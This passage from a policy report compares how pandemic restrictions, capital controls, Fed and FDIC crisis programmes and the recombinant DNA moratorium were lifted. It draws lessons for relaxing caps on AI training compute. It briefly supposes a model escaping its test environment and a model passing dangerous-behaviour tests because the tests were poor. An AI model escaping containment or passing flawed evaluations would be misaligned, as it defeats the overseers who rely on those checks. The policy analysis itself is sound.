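The Federal Constitutional Court refused in May to suspend the curfew while it considered the case, and in November it upheld the curfew, the limits on meeting people and the school closures. It held that the measures interfered seriously with fundamental rights, and that a general curfew was acceptable only in a situation of extreme danger. But it gave parliament room for judgement while the science was uncertain. The law also survived partly because it tied the restrictions to local infection levels and set an early date for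 them to expire.

The court also considered whether a statute could impose restrictions directly. Usually a local authority issues an order, and the people affected can ask an administrative court to overturn it. Under the emergency brake there was no such order to challenge. The court accepted the direct restrictions, but it ruled almost five months after the law had expired. A company subject to an automatic AI restriction would have the same difficulty, so the law should give it a quick way to dispute whether the trigger has occurred.

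It is hard to tell how much the brake reduced infections. The national incidence peaked at about 170 in the last week of April and fell below 100 by mid-May. The peak came days after the law took effect, too soon for the law to have caused the turn, because people take several days to develop symptoms, get tested and appear in the figures. Vaccination and warmer weather were also reducing infections, and many districts had tightened their rules before the law required it.

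As more people got vaccinated, the same number of infections led to fewer hospital admissions, so the incidence soon became a worse guide to danger. Wollenschläger, a law professor who gave parliament an expert opinion on a later bill, explained that the existing law made the seven-day incidence the decisive measure, with thresholds at 35 and 50. In September parliament made hospital admissions the main measure. England's tests were vaguer, so ministers could take account of vaccination without new legislation.

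In November 2021 Germany's incidence passed 400, four times the level at which the brake used to engage. Vaccination made that less dangerous than it would have been in April, but hospitals in Bavaria were so full that the air force flew intensive care patients elsewhere. The brake could not engage again because it had expired in June along with the restrictions. A government that wants automatic reinstatement has to keep the trigger in force after the restrictions end.

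### What happened to transmission after restrictions ended

England chose four weeks based on an assumption about how soon the effects of lifting a restriction show up. *The temporal association of introducing and lifting non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Li and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest test of this. Li and colleagues studied 131 countries in the first seven months of 2020 and divided each country's history into phases during which the same restrictions applied, 790 in all. For each day of a new phase, they divided the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, by its value on the last day of the previous phase. A ratio of 1.25, for example, means that transmission had risen by 25%.

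| | After introducing a measure | After lifting a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change in R after 28 days | 3% to 24% lower | 11% to 25% higher |
| Median time until 60% of the full effect appeared | 8 days | 17 days |
| Measures with a statistically significant effect | Ban on public events | Reopening schools; allowing gatherings of more than ten people |

The danger from lifting a measure therefore took about twice as long to appear as the benefit of introducing one. One likely reason is that people stay cautious for a while after the rules allow them to mix. A government that sees no increase two weeks after a relaxation could easily conclude too early that it was safe. *Effects of public health interventions on the epidemiological spread*, a study of Thailand's first wave, reports that the government waited 14 days before each further relaxation. By Li and colleagues' figures, that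 would often be too short, but Thailand had so few infections that the risk was acceptable. It began easing only after seven days with fewer than ten new cases, and by the third of its five phases it was recording no local cases.

The sizes of the effects are less certain than the delay, and most of the individual effects could not be distinguished from zero. Governments often changed several measures at once, and Li and colleagues had data on the rules but not on how far people followed them. The estimates of R also depend on testing, which expanded quickly in early 2020. The data end in July 2020, before vaccines and the Delta variant.

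Later work suggests that the effect of lifting a particular restriction is even harder to predict. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2*, which covers restrictions up to May 2021, reports that tightening was associated with falling transmission in Europe, but that loosening had mixed results on every continent. *Geographical Variation in SARS-CoV-2 Transmission Potential in Massachusetts* reports that the state's school closures and limits on gatherings in 2020 were associated with a 14.7% fall in R, while its reopening phases had no statistically significant effect.

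England had better data than almost anywhere else, because researchers regularly tested random samples of the population instead of relying on people who chose to get a test. *Trends in SARS-CoV-2 infection prevalence during England’s roadmap out of lockdown* uses these samples to estimate R after each relaxation. R rose from 0.76 in lockdown to 1.39 after schools reopened on 8 March, then fell to 0.39 after the rules on meeting outdoors loosened on 29 March. Schools closed for Easter that week, which is a much better explanation for the fall than the rule change. R then rose to 1.07 after Step 2 and 1.28 after Step 3, when Delta was also spreading.

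The final step, on 19 July, was even more surprising. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, had said it was almost inevitable that cases would then reach 100,000 a day, but reported cases peaked at around 50,000 just before most restrictions ended and then fell for a week. Schools had closed for the summer and the European football championship was over, but few people had predicted the fall. Experts with daily figures and random samples could be wrong about both the size and the direction of a change, so drafters of AI agreements should not expect to attribute a good or bad outcome to one relaxation of a compute cap.

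### Were countries ready to ease?

In *Lessons learnt from easing COVID-19 restrictions* (2020), Han, Tan and colleagues compared nine high-income countries and regions in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. They identified five prerequisites for easing: knowledge of infection levels, public cooperation, capacity to test people and trace their contacts, hospital capacity, and border controls. They thought it obvious that a country should have good surveillance before reopening, but found that governments had often disregarded this.

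The countries also differed in how they made decisions. Japan, Germany and South Korea tied restrictions to infection thresholds. South Korea, for instance, had three levels of distancing rules, with boundaries at 50 and 100 new cases a day. Singapore, Norway and Spain moved through planned phases or dates, but their politicians had no explicit public criteria for deciding when to proceed. England's 2021 roadmap improved on its 2020 approach by publishing the tests months before ministers applied them.

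Han and colleagues recommend that a plan state the phases, the criteria for moving between them and the restrictions in each. This is good advice, but their study doesn't show that countries with such plans did better. It describes nine wealthy places as of September 2020, and several of them had large waves of infection that winter.

They also warn that a threshold may close a whole region because of an outbreak in one factory. In 2020 Germany had an early form of the emergency brake, set at 50 new infections per 100,000 people over seven days. (Han and colleagues give it as 50 *per day* for seven days, which would be seven times as high.) In June that year an outbreak at a meatpacking plant pushed the district of Gütersloh far above the limit, and the state reimposed a lockdown on the entire district. Two weeks later a court suspended the lockdown, because by then the authorities had had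 time to locate the infections and apply narrower rules.

### Bringing restrictions back

New Zealand had gone 102 days without a known local infection when new cases appeared in Auckland in August 2020. The government put the city back under strict rules within a day and lifted most of them less than three weeks later. In August 2021, it locked down the whole country after a single case. Auckland's lockdown lasted 107 days, and the government gave up on eliminating the virus about halfway through. Its alert system, legal powers and public support had all worked the previous year, but they were not enough to eliminate the Delta variant, which spread more easily.

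The Netherlands reversed course even faster. It reopened nightclubs on 26 June 2021 and closed them again on 10 July, after infections multiplied. Prime Minister Mark Rutte apologised for an error of judgement. Two weeks was long enough to correct the mistake because infections rose so steeply and the government was willing to admit it was wrong.

In England, reinstatement became mainly a political problem. In September 2021, ministers published a "Plan B" that included masks, home working and proof of vaccination at large venues. They put it into effect that December, when the Omicron variant arrived, but let people show a negative test instead. The House of Commons approved the entry checks by 369 votes to 126, but nearly 100 Conservative MPs voted against them, so the government needed the opposition's support to win. Prime Minister Boris Johnson could bring back a mild measure he had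 prepared in advance, but he would probably have had much more trouble with another lockdown.

Political leaders often blamed such difficulties on pandemic fatigue, the idea that people gradually stop complying because they are tired of restrictions. Patel and Sridhar (2020), in *We should learn from the Asia–Pacific responses to COVID-19*, warned that governments which eased too early would face repeated cycles of lockdown and release while compliance and trust were already falling. Other researchers tested parts of this claim:

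- Anna Petherick and colleagues, in a 2021 study of 14 countries, found that people kept their distance from others less as 2020 went on but wore masks *more*. Compliance fell for the costly behaviour and rose for the cheap one.
- Patricio Goldstein, Eduardo Levy Yeyati and Luca Sartorio studied 152 countries up to the end of 2020. After about four months of strict lockdown, restrictions did significantly less to reduce deaths. Part of the reason was that people moved around more despite the rules.
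- Frederik Jørgensen and colleagues surveyed eight countries and found that fatigue increased with the length and severity of restrictions, and that people who felt it were more dissatisfied with their governments.

The psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury disagreed with the usual account, pointing out in early 2021 that most people in Britain were still following the rules on distancing and hygiene. Compliance was much poorer for self-isolation, which many people could not afford because they would lose income. This fits well with Petherick's results, and both suggest that how hard it is to comply matters more than tiredness. A government can make complying easier, for instance with sick pay.

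### One emergency, several endings

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a global health emergency on 30 January 2020 and ended it on 5 May 2023. The declaration had never imposed lockdowns, and governments had lifted most of their restrictions long before it ended. Its end changed the WHO's advice. During an emergency, the organisation issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless it renews them. In August 2023 it replaced these with standing recommendations, initially valid until April 2025, which asked countries to keep monitoring the virus, reporting data and offering vaccines. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said he would not hesitate to convene another emergency committee if the danger returned.

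The United States declared two COVID-19 emergencies under different laws. Congress ended the national emergency in April 2023. The public health emergency, which the health secretary had renewed every 90 days, ran until 11 May, and some measures connected with it continued after that.

| Measure | Who ended it | Date | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guarantee of continuous Medicaid coverage | Congress, in a law of December 2022 | 31 March 2023 | Eligibility checks over more than a year |
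| US national emergency | Congress and the president | 10 April 2023 | The public health emergency |
| WHO global emergency | The director-general | 5 May 2023 | Standing recommendations from August |
| US public health emergency | The health secretary, by not renewing it | 11 May 2023 | Emergency authorisations for vaccines and tests |

Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows why the separate dates mattered. From March 2020 states received extra federal money if they kept everyone enrolled until the public health emergency was over. They therefore faced rechecking the eligibility of tens of millions of people at once, on a date that moved every 90 days. In December 2022 Congress separated the enrolment rule from the emergency. From April 2023 states could start removing people, and they had a year to begin all the checks. The extra funding shrank in three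 steps before it stopped at the end of 2023.

The withdrawal of money was well planned but less successful for patients. By autumn 2024, states had removed more than 25 million people from Medicaid, according to the health research organisation KFF. In about 69% of cases the reason was procedural, such as a missing form, so the state had not established that the person was ineligible. A gradual timetable does little good if the people carrying it out can't make accurate decisions at each stage.

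When the public health emergency ended, officials also had less information for deciding whether to bring restrictions back. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lost some of its power to require laboratories to report test results, and afterwards relied more on hospital admissions. An AI law could make the same mistake if developers' duty to report dangerous incidents depended on the same emergency declaration as a ban on training. Lawmakers should list the powers that depend on the declaration and give each its own end date.

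### How far the comparison with AI holds

The delay that Li and colleagues found probably has a longer equivalent in AI. After states raise a compute cap, developers need months to train a model at the new limit, and users need more time to discover what it can do. If states counted a stage from the day they decided to raise the cap, they would collect reassuring data about models built under the old one.

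Finding a suitable indicator is much harder. Germany could make its rule automatic because a public institute published a daily infection count for every district, and most people accepted it. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI danger. Training compute is easy to define, but its relation to capability changes as algorithms improve, much as vaccination changed what 100 infections per 100,000 meant. Incident counts rise when more people use AI or report problems, and a model may pass a test for dangerous behaviour because the test was poor. A fully automatic rule based on any of these measures could loosen restrictions for the wrong reason.

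Tightening is different because some triggers are events that inspectors can confirm, such as an undeclared data centre or a model that escapes its test environment. An AI agreement could therefore restore restrictions automatically after a confirmed event, as Germany did above its threshold, but require a judgement against published tests before relaxing them, as England did. Those tests should include numbers wherever possible, or a decision to relax restrictions will be open to the same criticism as the Commerce Department's decision in June 2026.

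Such a rule would also have to work much faster than the German one, which took four days from the first reading above 100 to the first restriction. That delay was tolerable because an epidemic usually grows over days and weeks. An AI agent can do a lot in a few hours, so OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to clear a security alert.

Errors were also easier to correct in the pandemic than they would be with AI. The Dutch government closed the nightclubs and infections fell again, although this could not help the people who had already died or developed lasting illness. Lowering a compute cap again would not remove the models that developers had already trained.

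The findings on fatigue apply only partly to AI. A lockdown depended on the daily behaviour of millions of people, whereas a cap on the largest training runs would depend on a few companies that inspectors can watch. But the cap would still need political support, and England's experience suggests that governments lose this before they lose their legal powers. A government that might need the strongest restrictions again should find out, before relaxing them, whether its legislature would vote to restore them. If it would not, the government should relax them in smaller steps.

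## How were emergency measures in finance withdrawn?

Most emergency measures in finance support companies, whereas a compute cap restricts them. In 2008 the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) lent to banks that could not borrow elsewhere, so ending those programmes took away something the banks wanted. Lifting a cap would instead give AI developers something they want. A bank may also leave a loan programme voluntarily, but few developers would choose to stay under a cap. The success of a method for withdrawing loans is therefore not enough reason to use it for lifting restrictions on AI.

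Capital controls, which stop people from moving money out of a bank or a country, are the closest match to limits on AI. Governments introduce them at the height of a crisis, and most of the people they bind want them gone. When the controls end, everyone who has been waiting to move money out might do so at the same time. Cyprus and Iceland both adopted controls after their banks failed. Cyprus took two years to remove them, and Iceland took more than eight.

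### Cyprus: repairs first, dates later

In March 2013 Cyprus agreed to a €10 billion rescue by European governments and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In return it closed Laiki, its second-largest bank, and made large depositors pay to recapitalise the largest, Bank of Cyprus. The banks stayed shut for almost two weeks. When they reopened on 28 March, customers could withdraw only €300 a day, and the government limited transfers within the country and abroad.

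The Cypriot government eased some capital controls within weeks, but it did not publish its full plan for lifting them until August. CyprusProfile's *Ministry publishes capital controls roadmap* gives the text of the plan, which set out four stages and the bank repairs required before each one.

| Stage | Main milestones | What the stage freed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New capital for Bank of Cyprus; a strategy for the co-operative banks | Domestic business payments above €300,000 without documents; business transfers abroad of up to €1 million, instead of €500,000 | By the end of October 2013 |
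| 2 | Rescue money for the co-operatives; new capital for Hellenic Bank; an approved restructuring plan for Bank of Cyprus | Fixed-term deposits; domestic transfers above €15,000 a month for a person or €75,000 for a company | From early 2014 |
| 3 | Mergers of the co-operatives; tangible progress at Bank of Cyprus | Cash withdrawals, cheques and new accounts | May 2014 |
| 4 | Progress with the rescue programme; the return of depositors' confidence | Transfers abroad | April 2015 |

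Most of these milestones were events that outsiders could confirm, such as a bank receiving new capital. They showed that the repairs were under way, but not whether people would keep their money in the banks. The government therefore also considered confidence and the banks' cash reserves before each step, though the published plan gave no figures for either. The euro area's rescue fund, the ESM (2013), found in a review that deposits kept leaving in the first months as the government relaxed the controls, and that this had used up an important part of the banks' reserves. By the start of the second stage, the ESM (2014) reported slower outflows and stronger reserves.

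The government also prepared for a step going wrong. In January 2014 a parliamentary committee approved up to €2.9 billion in state guarantees, which the banks could use as collateral in an emergency, according to the copy of the rescue terms in Dealnews (2014). The roadmap allowed the government to move faster if conditions improved, but it had no rule for reversing a step.

The plan had no dates, and ministers' forecasts were too optimistic. In CyprusProfile's *Capital controls to be lifted early 2014* (2013), the finance minister, Harris Georgiades, expected to remove everything except the limits on cross-border transfers in the first months of 2014. The domestic restrictions ended in May. Mondaq's *Relaxation of currency controls* reported that the rest were widely expected to go by the end of that year, but the last ones remained until 6 April 2015. The delays gave the banks time to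 finish their repairs. If the plan had set fixed dates, Cyprus would have had to either lift the controls too soon or publicly miss a deadline.

The condition for the final stage, that depositors trust the banks, was the weakest, because a government can hardly tell whether they do while it is stopping them from taking their money abroad. When Cyprus and its lenders revised the plan in 2014, the European Central Bank's stress test became the most important milestone (CyprusProfile, *23rd decree on restrictive measures for foreign banks adopted without changes*, 2014). An examiner outside the Cypriot government ran the test, which estimated whether banks would survive a severe recession and so gave evidence about conditions worse than the current ones.

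An AI agreement could include a similar test. Before anyone raised the cap for everyone, outside evaluators would study a few models above it in secure facilities. This test would be weaker than the one for banks because nobody has seen a superintelligence, whereas economists have seen many recessions.

Cyprus also exempted new money from its restrictions, which according to Mondaq applied only to funds already in the country's banks on 25 April 2013. Foreign investors could bring in money without fear of losing access to it, which helped the banks recover. Drafters of a compute cap could apply the same principle by giving easier terms to data centres built for inspection from the start.

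### Iceland: a two-year measure that lasted eight

Iceland's three largest banks failed within days of one another in October 2008, and its currency collapsed. At the end of November the authorities blocked most movements of money out of the country, expecting to need the controls for about two years. Kjarninn's *Iceland back on track eight years after bank collapse* (2017) reports that travellers had to show a bank their plane ticket before buying euros, and that exporters had to hand their foreign earnings to the central bank. Parliament repeatedly postponed the expiry date and in 2013 removed it, so here too a sunset clause did little to end the controls.

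The main obstacle to lifting Iceland's capital controls was the money they had trapped in the country. Foreign investors held krónur that they could not exchange, and the creditors of the failed banks had claims on Icelandic assets. In 2015 the government estimated the total at about 1,200 billion krónur, well over half of a year's national output. If the owners had all sold at once, the currency would have crashed again. Economists called the trapped krónur an overhang, and the danger resembles that of the overhang behind a compute cap.

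A new strategy in June 2015 dealt with this danger before it freed ordinary citizens. The estates of the failed banks could hand over part of their assets to the state or pay a one-off tax of 39%, and they chose to hand over assets. In June 2016 the central bank held an auction in which foreign holders could exchange their krónur for euros at a poor rate. The government then turned to everyone else:

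- From 21 October 2016 a new law eased the controls on people and companies in two stages, as Iceland's Ministry of Finance and Economic Affairs describes. The first let them invest or transfer up to 30 million krónur abroad a year, and in January 2017 the second raised this limit to 100 million.
- On 14 March 2017 the limits on households, companies and pension funds ended. The Government of Iceland (2017) stressed the importance of this for the pension funds, which had been unable to spread their risks by investing abroad.
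- Some foreign holders who had refused the earlier terms had to wait until 2019.

The authorities kept two safeguards. They continued to restrict the carry trade, in which investors borrow in a currency with low interest rates and lend in one with high rates, because it had brought in much of the money that later tried to leave. The Central Bank of Iceland (2017) also still required capital movements to be reported, so it could see whether money was leaving, and said it needed to assess the effects of lifting the restrictions. By contrast, the American health authorities gave up some of their equivalent information when the COVID-19 emergency ended.

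### Why the durations differed

Cyprus used the euro, so it had no currency of its own to collapse. Its banks could borrow from the European system of central banks, and its rescuers checked its progress every few months. Cyprus had also imposed the largest losses on depositors at the start, but Iceland spent years without deciding how much the creditors of its failed banks would lose. Iceland's two earlier strategies, in 2009 and 2011, left most of this problem unsolved.

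Cyprus and Iceland took almost the same time to lift their capital controls once each had a workable plan. Cyprus took 20 months from publishing its roadmap to removing the last control, and Iceland took 21 months from its 2015 strategy to the general lifting. Two cases prove very little, and Iceland was also lucky, because a tourism boom brought in foreign currency and the economy grew by 7.2% in 2016. But most of the difference in how long the two countries kept controls arose before 2015, when Iceland's controls protected the country without fixing the problem that made them necessary.

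A cap on AI could likewise last if governments agreed to it but nobody paid for the safety research or built the inspection system needed to relax it. Each milestone should therefore name who must do the work, as most of Cyprus's milestones did.

Cyprus and Iceland also lifted their capital controls in different orders. Cyprus freed the safest transactions first and transfers abroad last. Iceland first reduced the largest danger, partly through auctions, then lifted controls for almost everyone within a few months. The Cypriot order is easier to follow for AI, because inspectors can already identify some safe uses, and nobody can buy out an overhang of AI capability at auction. Governments could come closer to the Icelandic order by limiting the stock of chips before they raise a cap on training, an option Forethought considered.

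### Support that became too expensive to use

A central bank can wind down an emergency loan programme by charging a rate that is below what lenders demand in a panic but above what they charge in normal times, so that borrowers leave on their own as markets recover. Bernanke (2010), then the Fed's chairman, told Congress that many of its crisis programmes worked this way. One of them bought commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies use to pay wages and suppliers, and charged issuers without collateral about two percentage points above the expected overnight interest rate. This was attractive in late 2008, when many companies could not borrow for three months at any reasonable rate elsewhere. A year later private investors charged less, and companies went back to them.

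The Federal Reserve's *Monthly Report on Credit and Liquidity Programs and the Balance Sheet* (2010) shows how far use of the programmes had fallen before they closed. The figures are in billions of dollars, and those for 2009 are calculated from the changes given in the report.

| Programme | Late January 2009 | Late January 2010 | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar swaps with foreign central banks | 466 | Under 0.5 | 1 February 2010 |
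| Auctions of loans to banks | 416 | 39 | Last auction 8 March 2010 |
| Commercial paper purchases | 248 | 9 | 1 February 2010 |
| Loans of Treasury securities to dealers | 124 | 0 | 1 February 2010 |
| Cash loans to securities dealers | 32 | 0 | 1 February 2010 |
| Loans to help money market funds | 16 | 0 | 1 February 2010 |
| Loans backed by consumer and business debt | 0 | 46 | 31 March and 30 June 2010 |

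Four of the seven programs were already empty or almost empty, so closing them changed very little. The Federal Reserve also shrank its auctions of loans to banks. In July 2009 it cut each auction from $150 billion to $125 billion, after banks had been bidding for less than it offered. By February 2010 it was offering $50 billion, and in the last auction it offered $25 billion at a higher minimum rate.

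The last programme in the table had two closing dates. Loans against new commercial mortgage securities remained available three months longer than the programme's other loans because commercial property lending was still in serious trouble. In March, Bernanke (2010) put the credit outstanding under all the programmes at about $71 billion, down from a peak of $1.5 trillion at the end of 2008.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, used a fee in a similar way. From October 2008 it guaranteed new debt issued by banks and their parent companies. *The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program* explains that the FDIC started with a fee of 0.75% a year, well above the normal cost of such protection but far below its cost during the panic. The final fee ranged from 0.5% to 1%, depending on how long the debt lasted. When the FDIC extended the programme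 by four months in 2009, it added a surcharge on longer-term debt to encourage banks to leave. Only a few issuers used the guarantee during the extension, while banks sold debt without it.

The initial fee for the guarantee was probably too low. One study cited in the FDIC's account estimated a fair fee of about 2.55%, more than three times the fee originally proposed. Another found that six large companies saved almost $20 billion by using the guarantee, much more than they paid for it. A low fee made sense while the government wanted banks to join, but it gave them less reason to leave. The surcharge and the closing date helped offset this.

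The US Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program stopped guaranteeing new debt on 31 October 2009, but the government remained exposed to existing guarantees until the last ones expired in 2012. The FDIC's *Monthly Reports on Debt Issuance Under the Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program* (2009) show $307 billion of guaranteed debt a month before new guarantees ended. More than a year after they ended, $287 billion remained, according to the FDIC's *Monthly Reports Related to the Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program* (2010).

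The FDIC kept an emergency version of its guarantee programme open for six months after closing the main one. A bank hit by an unforeseen event could apply for a guarantee, for a fee of 3% a year, but none did. Keeping this version open cost very little and gave officials time to find out whether the markets had recovered.

Governments should not loosen a limit on dangerous AI training because developers are willing to pay to exceed it. Under withdrawal by price, a government could let developers train above a cap if they paid a high fee or bought expensive insurance, and lower the charge as safety improved. But a developer's decision to pay for a larger training run shows only that it expects to make money, whereas a bank's decision to stop borrowing from the Fed is evidence that private lending has recovered. The most reckless company might be willing to pay the most. An insurance premium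 would be more informative if insurers could estimate the risk and pay for the damage, but they could do neither for a catastrophe that no company could survive. Governments could still use fees to pay for inspections.

The FDIC's emergency version applies better to AI. After an AI restriction ends, a government could keep a strict procedure available for several months in case a problem appears, and it would lose little if nobody needed the procedure.

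### The announcement can do the work of the withdrawal

In 2013 the Fed was buying $85 billion of bonds a month to hold down long-term interest rates. On 22 May its chairman, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that the Fed might start to reduce, or "taper", the purchases at one of its next few meetings. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 1.9% the day before to almost 3% in early September. Investors also pulled money out of countries such as India, Indonesia and Brazil, whose currencies fell sharply. This episode became known as the taper tantrum.

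The Fed kept buying $85 billion a month throughout. In September it postponed the reduction, partly because the rise in interest rates might slow the economy, and it did not start buying less until January 2014. Ten-year rates fell as it withdrew the support, reaching about 2.3% when the purchases ended that October. Good economic news explains some of the rise in 2013, but the timing leaves little doubt that the announcement had a large effect.

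The Fed had tried to attach a condition to its plan. In June 2013 Bernanke said that unemployment would probably be around 7% when the purchases ended, but it reached 7% in November, before the Fed had begun to reduce them. Like infections in Germany after vaccination, the unemployment rate had become a poor guide to what the policymakers cared about, partly because some people had stopped looking for work. The Fed avoided a worse problem because it had called the 7% figure a forecast and not a binding rule.

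Ending capital controls had the same effect on a much smaller scale. Iceland announced on a Sunday that it would lift most of its remaining controls that Tuesday. On Monday the króna fell 3.5% against the dollar, according to InvestMacro's *Iceland holds rate, to ease FX volatility when needed*, and then recovered part of the loss. With only two days' notice, speculators had little time to act, and they had less reason to because the economy was strong.

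Central banks can also withdraw emergency support openly. Before the Fed reduced its bond purchases again in November 2021, it discussed the plan in public for months, and the announcement hardly moved interest rates. Investors seem to have reacted to similar news in 2013 mainly because it surprised them and because they took it as a sign that the Fed would soon raise its main interest rate too. Governments that plan to raise a compute cap should make clear that one step does not commit them to the next. Even a clear plan will affect AI developers before the cap changes, because they need months to order chips and prepare a training run, so governments should monitor the effects of a relaxation from the day they announce it.

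### How the United States gave up powers it had just used

For a time, the Fed's crisis programmes were also easy to restart. The Fed let its swap arrangements with foreign central banks expire in February 2010, then restored several of them 14 weeks later, when the Greek debt crisis made dollars scarce in Europe. In March 2020, during the COVID-19 panic, four of the first programmes revived ones from 2008 and 2009, according to Money and Banking's *The Fed goes to war part 3*. The Fed announced all four within a week. Its staff had the old designs, and it still had the legal power to use them, although Congress had narrowed that power in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

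Some of the 2020 programmes went further and supported large companies, medium-sized businesses, and state and local governments. Congress provided up to $500 billion to the Treasury to back the Fed's lending, a step that Labonte (2021), in *The Federal Reserve’s Response to COVID-19*, calls unprecedented. In November 2020 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend these programmes beyond the end of the year and asked the Fed to return the unused money. The Fed publicly disagreed because it wanted to keep the programmes as a backstop for the still-weak economy.

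In December Congress took back $429 billion and stopped new lending through the programmes. With one exception, it also barred the Treasury from using its emergency fund to back the same programmes again, so reviving them would need a new law. Senator Pat Toomey, who led the effort, had wanted to rule out similar programmes too, but the final compromise prohibited only the same ones. This allowed the Fed to create a new loan programme for banks in March 2023, backed by $25 billion from the emergency fund, within days of a large bank's failure.

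Supporters of the ban had a serious concern that the next administration would use a power meant for a financial panic to finance state governments that had spent too much. They could also point out that the programme for buying new corporate bonds never bought one, and that the programme for states and cities lent to only two borrowers. But low use was a poor reason to close the programmes for good, because much of their effect came from being available. Corporate borrowing recovered soon after the Fed announced that it would step in, before it had bought any bonds.

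A power to restore a limit on AI would have the same weakness. If it deters developers from taking risks, the government will rarely use it, and critics will call it unnecessary. Opponents of a power also have their best chance of abolishing it when an emergency ends, because its supporters want to show that normal life has returned. Legislators should therefore decide which powers will remain before they relax the restrictions, while they still remember why they needed those powers.

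The FDIC lost freedom in a similar way. Under Dodd-Frank, it can create another broad guarantee of bank debt only if the Fed and the Treasury agree and Congress passes a joint resolution. According to the FDIC's history, this could limit regulators in a future crisis. In March 2020 Congress approved such a guarantee until the end of that year, though the FDIC never needed it. A legislature can therefore return a power quickly if it is frightened enough, but it is much less certain to do so for an AI danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

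### Does AI need the opposite timing?

Banking regulators have a tool, the *countercyclical capital buffer*, that is designed to be tightened and loosened at different speeds. Under this part of the international Basel III rules of 2010, regulators make banks hold extra capital when lending is growing dangerously fast. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses. The extra amount normally ranges from zero to 2.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by their risk. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another £1 billion of capital for a 1% buffer.

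Regulators can release the countercyclical capital buffer immediately, but they must usually announce increases up to 12 months in advance. In a crisis, a lower requirement lets banks absorb losses and keep lending. If banks had to meet a higher requirement within days, they would probably lend less instead of finding new shareholders.

The Bank of England cut the UK's countercyclical capital buffer from 1% to zero on 11 March 2020, with immediate effect. In December 2021 it announced a return to 1%, which took effect a year later. The buffer reached 2% in July 2023, more than three years after the cut. Many other countries could not make a similar cut in 2020 because their buffers were already at zero.

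Limits on AI generally need the reverse, with fast tightening and slow loosening. Both approaches follow from the principle of moving quickly in the direction that reduces the immediate danger. That means relaxing a rule for a bank in a crisis but imposing one on a model that has escaped its test environment. Capital controls are already imposed quickly and lifted slowly. Cyprus restricted depositors as soon as its banks reopened and then took two years to lift the restrictions.

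Imposing a restriction quickly also gives people less time to act before it starts. If Cyprus had announced its controls a month in advance, depositors would have rushed to withdraw their money. Developers who expected a compute cap next year could rush to finish their largest training runs, and might cut safety work to meet the deadline. A treaty that takes months to negotiate will unavoidably give them some notice. The parties could reduce the rush by applying the cap to runs already under way, or by agreeing to a temporary freeze while they negotiate.

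Banks need notice because it takes them a year to find capital, but nobody needs time to comply with a looser rule. Loosening slowly instead gives inspectors and researchers time to learn whether the last step was safe. A government can therefore publish its conditions for loosening early and choose the date of each step only when it has the evidence, much as Cyprus did.

Tightening restrictions quickly can also be unsafe. When Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 in June 2026, everyone lost access, including organisations that used it to defend their computer systems. A hospital that depends on a model could lose access in the same way. New training runs can usually stop at once, because developers save copies during training and can resume later. For models already in use, an order should let the government exempt a short list of essential users from the first day, unless the model is dangerous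 even when they use it. The Commerce Department took two weeks to produce such a list, which it could have prepared in advance.

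## How were moratoria on risky biological research relaxed?

Moratoria on risky biological research are the nearest precedents for limits on AI, because in both cases there is no figure for tracking the danger, as health ministers could track infections and central bankers could track bank withdrawals. The biologists who paused their own experiments feared an accident that had never happened, and they disagreed about whether it could. In the 1970s, scientists paused some work with recombinant DNA, then loosened the rules category by category over about eight years. For research that makes viruses more dangerous, the US government replaced a pause with case-by-case review in 2017, then tightened its rules again in 2025.

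### Recombinant DNA: from pause to graded rules

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. Researchers cut open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, insert a foreign gene and put the loop back into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so people worried that an escaped bacterium might spread a toxin gene or a cancer virus.

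In July 1974 eleven scientists asked colleagues worldwide to defer two types of experiment: transferring new toxin or antibiotic-resistance genes into bacteria, and linking animal virus DNA to DNA that copies itself (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1974). They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The deferral was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

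The moratorium ended seven months later, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. It ended on the second condition, because the participants thought they could contain most experiments even though hardly anything was known about the hazards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) conceded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that little was known even about how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab. The participants sorted most experiments into four levels of risk, each with matching precautions, and continued to defer a few, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The levels were provisional, to be raised or lowered with experience.

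The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into rules. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after Asilomar, and the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, issued guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, which had airlocks and sealed cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves. They also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on weakened bacteria. At the middle level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. Each kind of experiment required a particular combination of physical and biological containment, and some experiments remained prohibited.

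The guidelines were mandatory only for researchers with NIH funding, though other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily. Congress considered 16 bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, studied the question. Talbot reports in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that none of the board members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the city agreed.

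### What justified each relaxation

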